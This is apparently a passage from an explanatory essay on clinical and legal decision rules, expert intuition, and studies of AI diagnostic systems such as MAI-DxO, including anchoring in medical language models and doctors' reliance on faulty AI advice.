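On the hospital's own records, the tree identified more of the heart attacks than the doctors had, with fewer false alarms. But the records covered fewer than 100 patients, so one or two different cases could have changed the result noticeably. The tree also predictably misses some heart attacks that occur without chest pain, which are more common in older people and those with diabetes. If the patient's electrocardiogram doesn't show the ST change, the second question leads to an ordinary bed.

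*A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* reports a larger test of a similar flow chart, which used nine clinical factors. The 468 patients came from a hospital whose data had not been used to build the chart. The chart did as well as the doctors. Combining it with their judgement caught as many heart attacks as the doctors did alone and raised the specificity of intensive-care admissions from 67% to 77%.

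The chart also classified 107 patients as low-risk, of whom 5% had heart attacks. Moving them all to ordinary beds would avoid about 102 unnecessary stays in intensive care but put about five heart attack patients in the wrong place. That would be worthwhile only if misplacing one heart attack patient did less harm than about 20 unnecessary stays.

A rule that was accurate on new patients did not always improve doctors' decisions. Hagen (1997) reports that a chest pain protocol built by the same statistical method made no significant difference to admissions in a later trial. Cook County Hospital in Chicago did better with a rule that used the electrocardiogram and three other predictors. HealthDay's *Deciphering a Heart Attack in the ER* (2002) quotes doctors there saying the rule had cut errors and saved lives. The published study by Brendan Reilly and colleagues supports part of this.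 The share of patients without serious complications who avoided closely monitored beds rose from 21% to 36%. The share of patients with complications who got such a bed rose from 89% to 94%, but that difference could easily have been chance.

### Scores for pretrial release

American judges often have only a few minutes to decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, partly by considering whether the person will return to court. In *Simple Rules to Guide Expert Classifications* (2020), Jongbin Jung and colleagues built a score that a judge could add up mentally from the defendant's age and number of missed court dates. They fitted a statistical model to past cases and rounded its weights to small whole numbers. They estimated that the score would lead to better decisions than the judges had made and do about as well as a machine-learning method that used all the available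 information.

This estimate involves some guesswork, because nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. Judges may also have noticed something about the defendant that wasn't in the records. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for this, but only releasing some of those defendants would test the estimate directly.

Adding more information to a score may not make it much more accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) studied COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting whether defendants will commit another crime. It was right about 65% of the time on defendants from a Florida county, while a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time.

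A tool can be similarly accurate for two groups but make very different errors for each. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. It had rated 28% of the Black defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 48% of the white defendants who did. In medical-testing terms, its sensitivity was higher for Black defendants and its specificity was higher for white defendants, so Black defendants bore more of the harm from false alarms.

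In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges across the state to consider such scores. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. A forecast that assumed judges would follow the scores exactly would have been wrong, however accurate the scores were.

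### When experts can trust their intuition

Some people make good decisions under pressure without following a written rule. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders said they rarely compared options. In about 80% of the decisions, they recognised a familiar type of situation and thought of an action that usually worked. They then imagined carrying it out, and changed or rejected it if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*. It resembles satisficing, except that the commanders tested an action by imagining it instead of trying it.

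In one of Klein's examples, a lieutenant led a crew into a house with what seemed to be a kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt uneasy, sensing that something didn't fit but not knowing what, and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement.

Stories like this show that intuition can work, but not how often it does. Commanders remember the hunches that saved a crew better than those that came to nothing, and Klein's interviews did not include an independent count of mistakes.

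Kahneman, who was more sceptical of intuition, worked with Klein to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those regularities. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the water is working, whereas a long-range political forecaster waits years for results, and the world may have changed by then. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

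Emergency medicine only partly meets these conditions. Symptoms help predict illness, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the patient collapsed the next day and went to a different hospital, and so may count the case as a success.

Some tasks give AI systems a regular environment and good feedback. Go has fixed rules, and a program gets a clear result at the end of every game. Training on mathematics and programming can also provide quick feedback, since a computer can check many of the answers. But these conditions are not enough if the training leaves out cases that will matter later. The Go program KataGo kept misjudging rings of stones, probably because this mistake rarely made it lose when it played against itself.

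Medical advice is harder to learn this way. A language model learns a great deal from textbooks and published cases, but those cases tend to be unusual and usually end with a known diagnosis. When a model advises a real patient, its developers seldom find out what happened. Ratings from users or doctors arrive sooner, but they measure whether an answer seemed good, so a wrong answer that sounds convincing can get a high rating.

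### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft designed its system MAI-DxO to avoid settling too soon on one explanation. In Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), one language model plays five doctors with different jobs:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest illnesses and updates it after each finding.
- One chooses up to three tests that would best separate those illnesses.
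- One looks for evidence against the leading explanation.
- One looks for cheaper ways to get the same information.
- One checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. A separate language model has the patient's file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it.

In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, fixed on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With the panel, its possible causes included poisons available in the hospital, and its questions covered hand sanitizer before it ordered any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

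The October 2026 *Science* paper on the system gives a similar example with GPT-5. A patient had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 concentrated on nerve disease and never found the cause. The panel connected the symptoms with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports the main results from *Science*. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases that were more typical, it scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%. 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) reports that doctors without reference materials scored 22% on the hard cases.

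Most of the advantage in accuracy seems to come from the underlying models. In the 2025 tests, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of the hard cases at an average cost of $7,850. The panel raised accuracy to 81.9%, an increase small enough to be chance, but cut the average cost to $4,735. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the system's gains were limited in emergency cases.

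The comparison with doctors is less clear than it looks from the scores. In the 2025 tests, all the doctors were generalists who couldn't consult colleagues or specialists, as they could in a hospital. 박 reports the same criticism of the *Science* study, since specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases. But even with the better score, from doctors who had reference materials, the gap is 47 percentage points, which is too large to dismiss.

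Every patient in the hard cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in healthy people. If only 1% of the people it examined were seriously ill, even a 5% false-alarm rate would make most of its diagnoses of serious illness wrong, as with the earlier test for a rare condition.

A simulated patient is also easier to examine than a real one. The model that has the patient's file gives clear answers and invents plausible results for tests that the real doctors never ordered. Real patients may forget things or get worse while they wait for a result. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

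An earlier study in *Science*, from April 2026, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on records of real emergency patients at the same hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) explains that the researchers graded diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and doctors in 55%. M3 Global Research reports that there were 76 patients, which makes the difference about nine people. The model worked from written charts, which already contained what doctors and nurses had noticed about each patient.

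### Anchoring in medical language models

The hand sanitizer and scurvy cases suggest that language models can hold on to a first impression, but a few examples can't show how often this happens. Other researchers have tested for this tendency by changing medical questions.

In a 2025 study, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A model that relies on familiar patterns may still choose an option that usually goes with the symptoms, even though working out the diagnosis should rule it out. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 9 to 38 percentage points. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini lost the least. Part of the drop may come from the new option itself, because people also find "none of the above" questions harder.

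Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) put one invented test, sign or disease into each of 300 short patient histories to see whether six models would accept it. The models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A prompt telling them to use only valid medical information lowered the average from 66% to 44%. The models seemed to treat whatever was in the history as true, so a mistake in a patient's notes could affect the diagnosis.

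Jonathan Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions in which the most familiar answer was wrong. Doctors averaged 66%, and the language models tested scored lower but often remained confident. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that, in a study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, models were consistently worse at listing the possible illnesses than at naming the final diagnosis. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning and web search, so the results probably understate what the models could do.

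Companies have since replaced most of these models, and Jhang found that irrelevant numbers hardly affect some of the newest ones. But a plausible diagnosis that fits most of the symptoms is harder to ignore than a random number, and GPT-5 missed the scurvy case by accepting such a diagnosis.

### When doctors accept wrong advice

A doctor who reviews the AI's answer can act as a verifier only if they can tell when the answer is wrong. Several experiments have tested whether doctors can do this by deliberately giving them faulty advice.

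In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically.

Experience reduces the errors that wrong AI suggestions cause, but doesn't eliminate them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. About 80% of their ratings were right when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, this fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 45% for very experienced ones.

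Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of good and bad AI advice. Hospital clinicians judged whether patients with breathing trouble had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and were right 73% of the time without help. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model with a built-in bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the harm.

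On those figures, using an AI model improves accuracy on average only if the chance that it has such a bias is below about 20%. A hospital that has never tested the model on its own patients may not know whether the chance is that low.

The way doctors use the advice may matter as much as its quality. At 15 clinics in Nairobi, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a system that reviewed clinicians' notes as they worked and interrupted them only if it found a serious problem. Because the clinicians formed their own opinion first, the AI's answer was less likely to become their starting point. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study did not find a significant difference in how patients felt later. OpenAI, whose model the system used, helped run the study.

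AI can also help hospitals decide where to direct human effort. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read each low-risk image, and two read each high-risk image, where a second reading was most likely to prevent an error. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the comparison group, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

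### The case for acting on a rule of thumb

Rejecting a fallible rule makes sense only if something better is available. Doctors in Michigan sent nine out of ten patients with suspected heart attacks to coronary care, so even a crude decision tree could improve on their decisions. In the comparisons with MAI-DxO, experienced doctors working alone also missed many difficult diagnoses.

General statistics about human error are less useful here. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people cause 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. People make most of the decisions in those industries, so they will make most of the wrong ones too, even if a machine would do no better. The review adds that blaming people can hide other causes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, unclear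 signals on the control panel contributed to the operators' mistakes.

Delay can also do more harm than a mistake. Anand Kumar and colleagues (2006) studied patients with septic shock, a severe reaction to infection. During the first six hours after the patients' blood pressure fell, each hour without effective antibiotics was associated with an average drop in survival of 7.6%. If an hour of tests would prevent 2 deaths in 100 by improving the choice of drug, but the delay would cause 7, the doctor should treat at once and do the tests afterwards. Kumar's figures don't prove that delay caused all the extra deaths, since hospitals may have treated the patients differently in other ways too.

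This argument is strongest when the quick action can be corrected later. A doctor can change antibiotics when the test results arrive but can't undo an unnecessary operation.

### The case against

A rule can perform well for years and then fail on patients unlike those it was used on before. The ankle rules mostly stayed reliable in new countries, as did the heart attack chart at a second hospital. The low scores among soldiers and in the Australian records show that a rule's performance can depend heavily on who the patients are and how staff use it. For language models, the closest evidence comes from Bedi and colleagues' altered questions, where a small change made familiar patterns misleading.

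Shared errors make such failures harder to notice. Jabbour's biased models drew clinicians towards the same wrong answer. If every hospital in a region used the same biased model, doctors might come to see its bias as normal, and an opinion from another hospital would no longer help.

Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Kahneman and Klein warned against trusting it in people, and models in several of these experiments gave wrong answers without apparent doubt. Doctors are most likely to believe a wrong answer when it sounds confident.

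Ordinary tests are often too small to rule out rare disasters. Even if a system made no mistakes in 304 cases, it could still have an error rate of about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 cases without a failure, and those cases would have to resemble the ones in actual use.
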